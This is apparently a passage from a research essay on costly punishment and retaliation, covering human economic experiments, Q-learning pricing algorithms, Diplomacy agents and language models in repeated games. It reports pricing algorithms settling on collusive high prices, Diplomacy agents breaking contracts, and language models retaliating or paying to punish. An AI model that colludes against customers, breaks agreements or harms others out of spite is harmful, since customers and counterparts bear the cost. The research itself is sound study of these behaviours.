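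Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008), in *Winners don't punish*, found that the option to punish did not significantly change average earnings in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The 104 participants played in pairs, with a 75 per cent chance of another round after each one. In each round a player could cooperate, which cost 1 and gave the other player 2 (or 3 in a second version); defect, which took 1 from the other player; or punish, which cost 1 and made the other player lose 4. The option to punish raised cooperation from 21 to 52 per cent of moves in the first version and from 43 to 60 per cent in the second.

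The more people punished, the less they earned. In the first version, the five highest earners never punished. Successful players tended to answer defection with defection. If the other player defected again, this gave them 0, while punishing would have given them −2. Punishment seldom restored cooperation and sometimes started a feud. One pair ended with −20 and −14 after a defection led to punishment and then to retaliation. Dreber and colleagues conclude that costly punishment escalates conflicts and may have evolved to establish dominance instead of cooperation.

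Their comparison does not show that the threat of punishment was useless, because even players who never punished could benefit from it. Their opponents did not know they would never punish, and may have cooperated out of caution. Some winners may therefore have benefited from a threat that the losers paid to maintain. Since average earnings stayed about the same, the gains from extra cooperation seem to have roughly equalled the cost of punishment.

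*When Punishment Pays* raises a different objection to the experiment by Dreber and colleagues. In most experiments people first decide whether to cooperate and then whether to punish, but in this one they had to give up a chance to cooperate in order to punish. Dreber and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it gives punishing a realistic opportunity cost. Their players could also retaliate, which many public goods experiments prevent by hiding who punished whom.

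Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, also studied pairs, but made some players stronger than others. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated. Punishing them as well had no further benefit, and in some circumstances it made them more likely to defect and retaliate. The evidence against costly punishment is fairly consistent for pairs, but we can infer less from it about larger groups.

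### Ten rounds and fifty

Dreber and colleagues acknowledged that punishment might be beneficial in longer games. Later in 2008, Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested this in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* with fixed groups that played a public goods game for either 10 or 50 rounds. Over 50 rounds, groups that could punish earned much more than groups that could not, according to Bryner's article *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*. There was no such gain in the 10-round games.

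The gain in the long games came partly from higher contributions and partly from less need to punish. Gächter told Bryner that free riders know there are punishers about, so punishment "just works as a threat." The groups were becoming more like players who use grim trigger and never have to carry out the threat.

A made-up example shows how much the length of the game can matter. In the first five rounds, a group loses 30 tokens per round because it spends more on punishment than it gains from better cooperation. From the sixth round on, it earns 20 tokens more per round than it would have without punishment.

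| Game ends after | Early losses | Later gains | Net effect on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | −150 | 0 | −150 |
| 10 rounds | −150 | +100 | −50 |
| 13 rounds | −150 | +160 | +10 |
| 50 rounds | −150 | +900 | +750 |

The punishments are the same in every row, but they produce a net loss if the game ends after ten rounds and a large net gain if it lasts fifty. An experiment that stops early therefore makes punishment look worse than it would be in a lasting group. However, people who may soon part have less reason to accept the early losses.

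Cooperation was still fragile at the end of the long games. *Discover* reported that average earnings fell sharply in the fiftieth and final round, when some players held back contributions and others punished without fear of retaliation. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that the experiment restricted how players could punish. If people can pursue feuds, a group may take much longer to reach the peaceful rounds that make punishment worthwhile, or may never reach them.

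### Punishing people who contribute

In the experiments so far, most of the punishment has fallen on free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with 1,120 university students in 16 cities and found that in some cities people punished high contributors as much as low ones. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. A player could pay 1 token to deduct 3 from someone else, the same ratio as in the AI experiments of *Internal vs. External*.

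Herrmann and colleagues define antisocial punishment as punishing someone who gave at least as much as the punisher. It varied widely between cities, much more than the punishment of free riders did. The table gives average contributions out of 20 for seven of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
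| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, more clearly in some than in others, and made no significant difference in the other five. When punishment was possible, students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

Antisocial punishment weakens the incentive to contribute, because a free rider who expects punishment either way has little reason to start giving. In cities with more antisocial punishment, people punished for giving too little raised their contributions by less. Herrmann and colleagues also compared individual groups and found that each additional point of antisocial punishment was associated with contributions about 2.2 tokens lower in later rounds, or 1.3 after allowing for differences between cities. Each additional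 point aimed at free riders was associated with contributions about 0.5 tokens higher.

These are correlations, and some of the causation may run in the other direction. Cities with more antisocial punishment already had lower contributions in the first round, before any punishment. Students there may have expected contributors to suffer, or the same attitudes may have led them both to give little and to punish those who gave more.

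Revenge seems to explain much of the antisocial punishment. Across the 16 cities together, people who received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. They could not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Fehr and Gächter had already suggested such "blind revenge" as one of several reasons why some players punished people who gave more than average. Herrmann and colleagues also consider a taste for dominance, suspicion of people who seem too generous, and resentment of contributors who make others look bad.

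Some antisocial punishment may be an attempt at enforcement. A player who gives 10 tokens and punishes someone else who gives 10 may want both of them to give more. The classification depends only on how much each player gave, so it doesn't show that the punisher opposed cooperation.

Antisocial punishment was more severe in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker civic norms. Herrmann and colleagues measured civic norms by how strongly people condemn tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. They conclude that informal punishment works better where courts and police also work well. That would be unfortunate, because people most need informal punishment where courts and police are weak. But the players were all students, and a sample from one university may not represent a whole country.

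### Do punishers only want to close the gap?

Someone who punishes a free rider may want better behaviour, may want the free rider to suffer, or may dislike earning less than the free rider does. In *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) tested the last explanation by varying how much punishment costs and how much it takes away. Paying 1 token to take 3 from the free rider changes the gap between their earnings by 2, while paying 1 to take 1 leaves the gap the same.

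When punishment could change the earnings gap, cooperators punished defectors almost exclusively, while defectors also punished cooperators a good deal. When it could no longer change the gap, defectors stopped punishing, but cooperators spent about two and a half times as much on punishment as before. Cooperators were clearly not punishing just to make earnings more equal.

The defectors behaved much as the simple model of spite described earlier predicts, in which β is the weight a player puts on the other's loss. If β is 0.5, paying 1 to take 3 is worth −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 to the player, but paying 1 to take 1 is worth −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. A player with any β between 1/3 and 1 would pay in the first case but not the second. Such a player may be trying to get ahead, and harms others only when the price is low enough relative to their loss.

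The same explanation fits the cooperators only if β is greater than 1 towards defectors and close to 0 towards other cooperators. They would then care more about a token the defector loses than about one of their own. Falk and colleagues conclude that retaliation, a desire to harm people who have acted unfairly, is the most important motive behind fairness-driven punishment. But changing the price of punishment does not rule out deterrence, since a cooperator might pay more to make sure the defector learns a lesson.

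People do respond to the price of punishing in other settings. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* followed successive generations of players, in which earlier players advised later ones. When punishing was free, it remained common throughout. When it cost 1 cent, it disappeared by the fourth generation in one series, then returned.

People's willingness to punish also does not depend on their willingness to cooperate. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* compares people who tend to free ride with people who cooperate when others do, and reports that the two groups punish about equally when someone gives less than the punisher did. The free riders also contribute more when they could be punished. So seeing someone punish a free rider is poor evidence that the punisher would have cooperated without the threat of punishment.

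### When the target never finds out

Hiding the punishment gives a clearer test of deterrence. In *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, Fudenberg and Pathak (2010) had strangers play a public goods game without learning the results of the punishment stage during the game. If people punished because they hoped to prompt further punishment that would eventually benefit them, they should have punished less when it was hidden. They punished slightly more, and earnings also rose slightly. Cooperation evidently depended on what players expected, since they could not see whether anyone was punishing.

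However, the targets learned about it after the game, so they might have behaved better outside the laboratory. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, removed this possibility. In their game, two investors could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a trustee. The money grew to between two and six times its original amount, and the trustee then returned none, a quarter or half of one investor's share. One investor could then spend up to 5 more francs to punish the trustee, who lost 20 centimes for every 10 spent.

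In the "open" condition, the trustee received a letter about the punishment. In the "hidden" condition, the trustee lost the money but never learned that anyone had taken it. The final payment did not reveal the punishment, because the trustee did not know exactly how much money had come in or how much the computer had sent to the other investor. The punishers, 111 men, had to pass a quiz to show that they understood this. Each then made decisions in 54 games with different people.

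Participants spent more on punishing trustees who returned nothing than on punishing those who returned half, even when the punishment was hidden. This was true of victims and of onlookers who had only seen someone else lose money. The effect was weaker for onlookers, and the difference in their spending fell just short of statistical significance.

To check whether people were only reacting to unequal payoffs, Crockett and colleagues included games in which a computer decided how much the trustee returned. People punished less in those games, particularly when the amount returned was zero. So they cared about what the trustee chose as well as who ended up with the money. This is good evidence of a retributive motive, which is a conditional form of spite under the Center on Long-Term Risk's definition.

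People punished unfair trustees more in the open condition, so they seem to have wanted to send a message too. Crockett and colleagues admit that the message may itself have been a way to hurt, since learning that someone has punished you is unpleasant. The difference between open and hidden punishment may therefore overstate how much people care about deterrence. A few people punished trustees who had returned half, about equally in both conditions. This suggests that they wanted to do damage rather than send a message.

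The hidden condition doesn't fully explain why people punished. In ordinary life, cheats often find out that someone has punished them, so punishing can work, and people might keep the habit in a laboratory where it serves no purpose. Someone acting out of habit need not want the cheat to suffer. Fudenberg and Pathak's result is somewhat at odds with this explanation, because hiding the results of punishment made their game less like ordinary life, yet people did not punish less.

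### What punishers say about their motives

Crockett and colleagues also asked the punishers why they had punished. On a five-point scale, they rated deterrence 3.06 on average and retribution 1.75. Their retribution ratings had no detectable relationship with how much they spent on hidden punishment.

A review of research on revenge by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019), which the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes, finds a similar mismatch. People cite deterrence when asked to justify revenge, but when they decide how severe it should be, they give more weight to how bad the offence was than to whether the punishment would prevent another. The review concludes that deterrence may be one of the least influential immediate motives for revenge.

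That conclusion may be too strong. In Crockett and colleagues' study, people who said they cared more about deterrence tended to spend more on open punishment relative to hidden punishment (a correlation of 0.42). Punishing a partner one will never meet again can also protect that person's next partners, as it seems to have done in Zurich, although the review counts such punishment as evidence against deterrence. People's reports about deterrence are therefore some evidence of why they punish, but their denials of retribution are very weak evidence.

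### Are these groups in conflict?

Under the costly-harm definition, every punishment in these experiments is conflict, because the punisher and the target both lose money in that round. This includes punishment of free riders by students in Boston and punishment of contributors by students in Athens. A group that cannot punish has no conflict, even if nobody contributes and all four members earn 20 when they could have earned 32. Free riding does not count as costly harm because each free rider earns more by not contributing.

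Under the welfare-loss definition, that last group is in conflict because all four members would prefer to have 32. The definition excludes a group whose members all contribute everything because they fear punishment.

It is harder to classify a round in which three contributors each pay 1 token to punish a free rider. The contributors end with 23 tokens each and the free rider with 30.8, so all four would have preferred full cooperation, which gives each of them 32. The round is conflict if full cooperation counts as an available alternative. If it doesn't, a more realistic comparison is with how the same people behaved when they could not punish. In Fehr and Gächter's partner groups, average earnings were higher with punishment from the fourth round on, but habitual free riders did worse over the whole game. The free riders would have preferred to drop the punishment stage and some of the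 others would not, so this comparison offers no alternative that everyone preferred.

In Athens, punishment may have left whole groups worse off. Players contributed an average of 6.4 tokens without punishment, which implies earnings of about 23.8 tokens per person per round. With punishment they contributed an average of 5.7, which implies earnings of about 23.4, even before subtracting the tokens they spent on punishing others and lost by being punished. If every member of a group lost in this way, the punishment was conflict even when compared with how that group would actually have behaved without it.

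Hidden punishment reduces both people's earnings and can't improve the target's behaviour. If only money counts, it looks like the most wasteful case, and it is conflict under both definitions. But if the punisher would rather spend 10 centimes to make a cheat lose 20 than keep the money, the punishment is like any other spiteful harm under the welfare-loss definition, and is conflict only if the cheat could have paid the punisher to hold back.

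## Pricing algorithms and Diplomacy agents that retaliate

Experimenters have to infer people's reasons for punishing from a handful of choices, but they can read a simple pricing algorithm's whole strategy, including what it would do in situations that never come up. Economists have used this to study whether pricing algorithms learn to punish one another.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) puts two such sellers in a simulated market. Their products are similar and cost 1 to make, and in each period each seller chooses one of 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. In a one-period market the equilibrium price would be about 1.47. Their combined profit would be highest at about 1.93, where each would make 51 per cent more profit than at the equilibrium price.

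Both sellers use Q-learning, a simple method by which a program improves through trial and error. Each keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the two might have charged in the last period and a column for every price it could charge now. That makes 225 rows and 3,375 entries. An entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the seller revises the one entry it has just used:

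new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit this period + δ × best entry in the next row).

The number α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. It is 0.15 in the main runs, and δ is 0.95. The sellers choose prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest entry in the current row. Nobody tells them to cooperate, and they cannot communicate.

Learning took hundreds of thousands of periods or more. By the end, the sellers were earning 85 per cent of the extra profit that monopoly prices would have brought them.

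To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for one period, to the level that would earn it the most immediately, and then let it return to its own strategy. The other seller cut its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. A rival that had been charging 1.78 typically cut its price to about 1.54. More than 95 per cent of the forced cuts were unprofitable, and on average they cost the seller 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profits. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to punish cheating for a while and then cooperate again.

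Calvano and colleagues had other evidence that threats keep prices up. If they do, sellers that cannot remember past prices or that give little weight to future profits should compete, and they very nearly did. Also, after a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues thought this was hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to where they had been.

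### Why competition law cares

Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, and two programs that never communicate don't make any. But under Joseph Harrington's economic definition (2018), which Calvano and colleagues adopt, firms collude when their strategies reward each firm for keeping prices above the competitive level and punish it for departing from those prices.

By this definition, a high price is collusion only if a threat supports it. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) presents a model of two algorithmic sellers that rules out every channel for collusion and still repeatedly produces collusive prices. It concludes that coordinated price rises are not evidence of collusion without further evidence, such as inside information about the algorithm. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses the term more broadly, applying "algorithmic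 collusion" to any prices above the competitive level, while acknowledging recent work that warns against conflating such prices with collusion.

Customers pay the same high price either way, but the remedy may differ. If the sellers are threatening each other, a regulator can try to stop the threats. If they have merely failed to discover that undercutting is profitable, better algorithms might bring prices down without a regulator's help. Calvano and colleagues say that firms would probably soon abandon programs that made such large mistakes.

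### Price rises start price wars too

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, checked whether the sellers really punish. They trained 1,024 pairs in the same market for 2 million periods each and then switched off learning and experimentation so the tables no longer changed. On average, prices ended two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When they forced one seller to cut its price, the rival cut its own in 1,013 pairs, and both sellers returned to their old prices in 1,006.

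They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level instead. This helps the rival, which gains customers, yet in 960 pairs the rival responded by cutting its price, to about 1.51 on average, before both recovered. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found price wars after price rises, as well as algorithms that settled on outcomes worse than the competitive equilibrium and penalised any departure from them.

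The price wars are therefore not specifically a response to being undercut. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge, they could still be punishment, because a strategy like grim trigger may treat any departure from the usual price as a breach, even an increase.

They also examined the recovery. When both tables are fixed, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. There are only 225 pairs, so the prices must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of sellers, every starting point led to the same final price or cycle of prices, so their prices return to it after any disturbance.

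Calvano and colleagues had found much the same in 92 per cent of their runs and took it to mean that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared the trained sellers with tables of random numbers. After a disturbance, prices returned to their old level in 70 per cent of trials with random tables and 99 per cent with trained ones. The trained sellers also recovered faster, in about 5 periods instead of 14. Training clearly has an effect, but recovery is weak evidence of forgiveness if random tables so often produce it. The extra drop after a small cut is not decisive either, since a system with a single resting point can still reach it indirectly.

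### Does cheating pay?

The forced one-period price cut lost money for the seller that made it in 946 of the 1,024 pairs, or 92 per cent. On average, that seller gained 0.035 in the period of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards. This calculation assumes that the seller immediately returns to its old strategy, but a seller that anticipated the retaliation might do something else.

Suppose A and B play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor δ of 0.9. A's strategy is always to cooperate. B defects for one round if A has just defected while B was cooperating, and otherwise cooperates.

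| What A does | A's payoffs | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3, 3, 3, 3 … | 30 |
| Defects once, then cooperates | 5, 0, 3, 3 … | 29.3 |
| Always defects | 5, 1, 5, 1 … | 31.1 |

A would do better by defecting all the time, because B keeps returning to cooperation after it retaliates. An experimenter who forced A to defect only once would miss this and conclude that B's retaliation makes defecting unprofitable.

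Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each seller's best plan against its partner's fixed table, allowing for all of the partner's later reactions. These plans raised discounted profits by 17.5 per cent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already doing as well as they could, and only one pair consisted of two such sellers.

The retaliation therefore deters a single price cut but not a well-planned series of cuts. Prices stay high because neither seller tries such a series. The sellers experiment less as training goes on and spend nearly all their time around the same few prices, so many of their value estimates for other situations rest on a handful of early trials or remain at their starting values.

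If this explanation is right, coordination should weaken when there are more possible prices, because the same amount of experimentation has to cover more situations. With 15 prices, the sellers ended 64 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price, but with 200 prices they ended only 23 per cent of the way. Calvano and colleagues had found a smaller effect in sellers trained until their strategies were stable, which still made 70 per cent of the possible extra profit with 100 prices.

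den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, had already shown that the forced cut could mislead. They reduced the market to two prices, which made it possible to list every strategy, and constructed a pair in which one seller retaliates against a cut and the other does not. If the experimenter forces a cut on the seller that faces retaliation, prices fall and recover, and the cut loses money. But the retaliating seller could itself undercut forever without any response, and would earn 9 per cent more. Forcing a cut on that seller too would have exposed the problem here, but den Boer and colleagues also recommend testing permanent price changes.

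About 43 per cent of the pairs of Q-learners trained in this small market ended in an equilibrium with punishment, yet both sellers charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time. So some of the high prices had a real threat of punishment behind them, but many did not.

The best-plan result is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' finding that in about half of their runs, each seller was playing a best response to the other at the prices they had settled on. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this calculation considered only one price change at a time, which would explain the difference. They also retrained five pairs until the pairs met the original study's test for stability. The best plan then gained 10.4 per cent on average, so longer training narrowed the gap, though five pairs is a very small sample.

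### Unfamiliar partners

A seller that has learned a general rule for punishing cheats should be able to use it on a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different training runs, again with learning switched off. Average prices fell from 67 per cent of the way to the monopoly level to 13 per cent. Pairs whose members had charged the same price with their old partners did no better than other pairs.

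Calvano and colleagues had tried this with learning switched on. The sellers' share of the possible extra profit fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then rose as they adapted. They settled again in less than a tenth of the original training time, but earned somewhat less than before.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, were the first to switch learning off for this test. Their sellers, which chose among 20 prices, returned to competitive prices when paired with new partners. Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the sellers had learned strategies too specific to their training to work elsewhere. High prices could persist with new partners if each seller reacted only to its own last price, not its competitor's.

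A seller that never sees its rival's price cuts can't retaliate against them. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) found that such sellers can still learn something that resembles a punishment scheme, in which a seller that departs from its usual price then punishes itself, whatever its rival does.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched each seller with a program that plays grim trigger and starts out cooperating. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the sellers undercut it and so lost its cooperation for good. The sellers had no way of learning that this partner was different.

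These results rule out a general rule that the seller applies to every partner. I don't think they show that the original partners weren't deterring each other. Two firms that always charged 1.78 and punished any other price would clash with firms that did the same at 1.82, even if the threat within each pair was real. The evidence against deterrence is that cheating on the original partner would have been profitable.

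An algorithm's training partners also affect what it learns. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) trained Q-learners on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Grim trigger hardly ever emerged among learners that always had the same partner, but it was common among those that changed partners within larger groups.

### A seller that does punish

Q-learning can produce a genuine threat in a simple enough market. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), two sellers with no costs choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Sixty customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split equally if the prices are the same, as long as the price is no higher than 4. The algorithm learned to charge 4 if both sellers had charged 4 or both had charged 1 in the previous period, and to charge 1 otherwise.

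When two copies of this algorithm meet, each earns 4 × 30 = 120 per period. No plan for cheating does better overall. A seller that undercuts to 3 earns 180, then 30 in the price war, and then 120 again. With δ at 0.95, the first two periods are worth 180 + 28.5 = 208.5 to the cheater, compared with 120 + 114 = 234 for cooperating. Cheating at every opportunity is even worse, because the payoffs alternate between 180 and 30, an average of 105.

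This algorithm would do badly on two of the checks that seemed to count against punishment, because a forced rise to 5 would start the same price war as a cut, and prices return to 4 within two periods from any starting point. The best-plan calculation is therefore the most informative test of whether a threat deters.

People may not cooperate even when an algorithm's threat to retaliate is real. Normann and colleagues let some of their 300 participants have the algorithm set their prices, and let others take its advice or ignore it. By the last game, prices in both groups were lower than among participants who had no algorithm, partly because people overrode the algorithm's advice or undercut its prices.

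Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also wrote two punishing strategies by hand, using tables of the same size as their trained sellers'. One punishes a rival for exactly as long as it undercuts, and the other never stops punishing. The tables were therefore large enough to hold a proper punishment strategy, but training did not produce one.

### A faster algorithm

Q-learning is old and slow, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes that there is no evidence that firms use it widely. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studies a more modern method, soft actor-critic. It uses neural networks, so what it learns about one price also changes its estimates for nearby prices, and it can charge any price within a range.

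Over 100 runs, the sellers ended with an average of about 30 per cent of the possible extra profit. They needed about 50,000 periods, compared with roughly a million for Q-learning. At one period per hour, that is about six years instead of more than a century.

Frick then forced each seller in turn to cut its price for one period. The cut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of cases. In those cases the rival cut its price too, and both gradually returned to higher prices.

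| | Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Frick |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Q-learning | Soft actor-critic |
| Average outcome | 67% of the way to the monopoly price | 30% of the possible extra profit |
| One-period cut loses money | 92% of pairs | 36% of sellers tested |
| Best possible plan | Gains 17.5% on average | Not reported |
| Unfamiliar partners | Coordination falls by 80% | Left to future work |

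The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. On the only test they share, Frick's sellers deterred cheating less often than the Q-learners did. Frick describes the high prices in the successful cases as mutual best responses, but passing the test doesn't establish this, since the Q-learners also passed it and usually had a much better plan available. Frick also repeated the price cut for five periods, and 83 per cent of the cuts that had been unprofitable remained so. This is some evidence that the threat of retaliation was more robust, though a clever cheater might not keep repeating the same price.

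The 36 per cent counts sellers, so the share of runs in which neither seller could gain from the cut may be lower. A price cut can also lose money without any threat of retaliation. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41 per cent of cuts were unprofitable, probably because there was little to gain from undercutting.

In the other cases, cheating usually gained only hundredths of a per cent. Frick averages the gain over 100 periods, so 0.03 per cent amounts to about 3 per cent of one period's profit. A firm might not bother to cheat for so little, but the rival's response did not make cheating unprofitable.

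Frick's best evidence for punishment may be a single run that he examined in detail. After a small price cut, prices returned to their high level, but after a larger one they settled near the competitive level. In nine out of ten of the Q-learning pairs, prices ended at the same level whatever the disturbance. In Frick's run, the outcome depended on the size of the cut, as it would if the sellers were punishing serious cheating and forgiving minor lapses.

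Results from other algorithms are mixed on whether punishment sustains high prices. Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar (2025), in *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combined Q-learning with neural networks and found high profits without robust punishment. Frick mentions another modern method that reached more than 80 per cent of the possible extra profit in about 5,000 periods, but by charging high prices unconditionally. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reports that sellers run by language models wrote about fearing price wars and behaved in ways consistent with punishment. A seller that fears a price war may avoid cutting its price even if its rival would never have retaliated.

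### Diplomacy agents built to sanction

In other experiments, designers deliberately built agents that punish. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe. They negotiate before each turn and then write down their moves in secret, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár and colleagues (2022) let AI agents make contracts about their moves. Agents that could make contracts did better than agents that could not, but they were vulnerable to agents that agreed to a contract and then broke it.

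Kramár and colleagues tried two defences against Diplomacy agents that break contracts. Some agents stopped making contracts with anyone who had broken one. Others went further and tried to worsen the offender's position. The second defence greatly reduced the advantage of breaking contracts, and agents then mostly kept them.

The researchers added these sanctions to deter cheating, so there is no need to infer their purpose from a pattern of moves. The agents apply them to anyone who breaks a contract, so the threat doesn't depend on a history with a particular partner.

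However, an agent's purpose can differ from its designers'. If the agent's objective changes after a breach so that it counts the offender's losses as gains, the agent has a retributive motive, even though its designers only wanted to protect agreements.

### Neither enforcement nor spite

The pricing algorithms can do harm without either motive. When both Q-learners charge 1.78, each earns about 0.32 per period. If both drop to 1.54, each earns about 0.25. The price war leaves both worse off, so it is conflict by the welfare-loss definition if continued high prices count as an available outcome and the customers don't count as parties. It isn't costly harm, because a seller whose rival charges 1.54 earns about 0.25 by matching that price and only about 0.19 by staying at 1.78.

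The price war is mostly a by-product of training that left the sellers with poor estimates for situations they rarely met. It is not spite, because each entry in the table estimates only the seller's own profit. It also fails as enforcement in almost all of the 1,024 pairs, since at least one seller could still profit by cheating.

The algorithm in Normann and colleagues' market has no spite either, but its price wars do make cheating unprofitable. Someone who saw only a price cut, a short price war and a recovery could not tell the two kinds of seller apart.

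## Language models that hold grudges and pay to punish

Researchers study a language model's strategy by describing a game to it in words, giving it a record of the earlier rounds and asking for its next move. They can't read the strategy from a table, as economists could with the pricing algorithms. They usually start with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Retaliation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

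In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. The result was the same when the researchers reordered or renamed the options, or paid in dollars or coins instead of points.

This looks like grim trigger, but defecting was also the more profitable choice. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects against this program in the last nine rounds earns 45, while one who cooperates earns 27. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds when Akata and colleagues told it in advance what the program would do. They acknowledge that defecting can be the best reply in this game. When they instead told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it began cooperating again in the third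 round.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on ten games about cooperation, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public goods games. The models' opponents included fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, and the cheaper models also played each other. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated right after the other player cooperated or defected, pooled across all ten games.

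| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Affonso describes Claude Opus 4.6 as close to tit-for-tat and calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders", whose play is consistent with grim trigger. These figures can't establish that difference, because both strategies defect right after a defection, and a perfect tit-for-tat player would also score 0 in the last column. The strategies differ only when an opponent defects and later returns to cooperation, as Akata and colleagues' program did, and the pooled rates don't separate those rounds from the others.

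The labels also depend on very few decisions. Affonso ran the most expensive models only once for each combination of game and opponent. Claude Opus 4.6 forgave about 8 of 179 defections, and Gemini 3 Pro about 5 of 181. GPT-4.1 forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro but is not labeled a grudge-holder. The result for Gemini 3 Flash is better supported, since it forgave only about 6 of 1,875 defections.

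The models played a known number of rounds, and some changed their behaviour completely in the last one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of its 61 games in the ninth round and in none in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 40 of its 72 in the ninth and 41 in the tenth. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may not have reasoned backwards from the last round.

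Gemini 3 Pro defected against everyone in the last round, which suggests that it had been cooperating because of how the other player might react later. Other players' threats therefore probably work on it. We can't learn much from the last round about why it retaliates, because it defected against all players, whatever they had done earlier.

### Punishment or self-protection?

A model that answers defection with defection may be punishing the other player. It may also be defecting to avoid scoring 0 if the other player defects again, or because defection scores more whatever the other player does. Some opponents in Affonso's study defected in every round, so each attempt to restore cooperation with them would have lost the model a point without changing their behavior.

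Retaliation in this game is therefore not costly harm, and it is poor evidence of a wish to punish. A better test gives the model a separate option whose only effect in that round is to lower both its own payoff and the other player's.

Li and Shirado (2025) set up two such tests in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. In the first, the model and a partner each start with 100 points, and each can give 50 to the other, who receives 100. In the prompt, the model gave and its partner did not, so the model has 50 points and the partner has 200. The model can then pay 6 points to take 30 from the partner. In the second test, the model is a bystander. One player takes points from another, gaining 30 while the victim loses 50, and the model can pay 6 to take 30 from the offender.

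Li and Shirado ran each test 100 times per model. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Model | Type | Punished as victim | Punished as bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13 | 98 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ordinary | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Reasoning | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 90 | 95 |
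| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 79 | 100 |

Reasoning made the OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet less likely to punish when they were the victim. When they were bystanders, the OpenAI and Google reasoning models also punished less than their ordinary counterparts, but the DeepSeek and Anthropic ones punished more.

Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning pushes models towards individual self-interest. That fits o1, which also cooperated in only 16 of 100 one-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 95 for GPT-4o. It fits DeepSeek-R1 less well. R1 never cooperated in 100 such games, yet it paid to punish in most of its trials as a victim and all of its trials as a bystander. In this, R1 resembles the human free riders who punish as readily as cooperators do.

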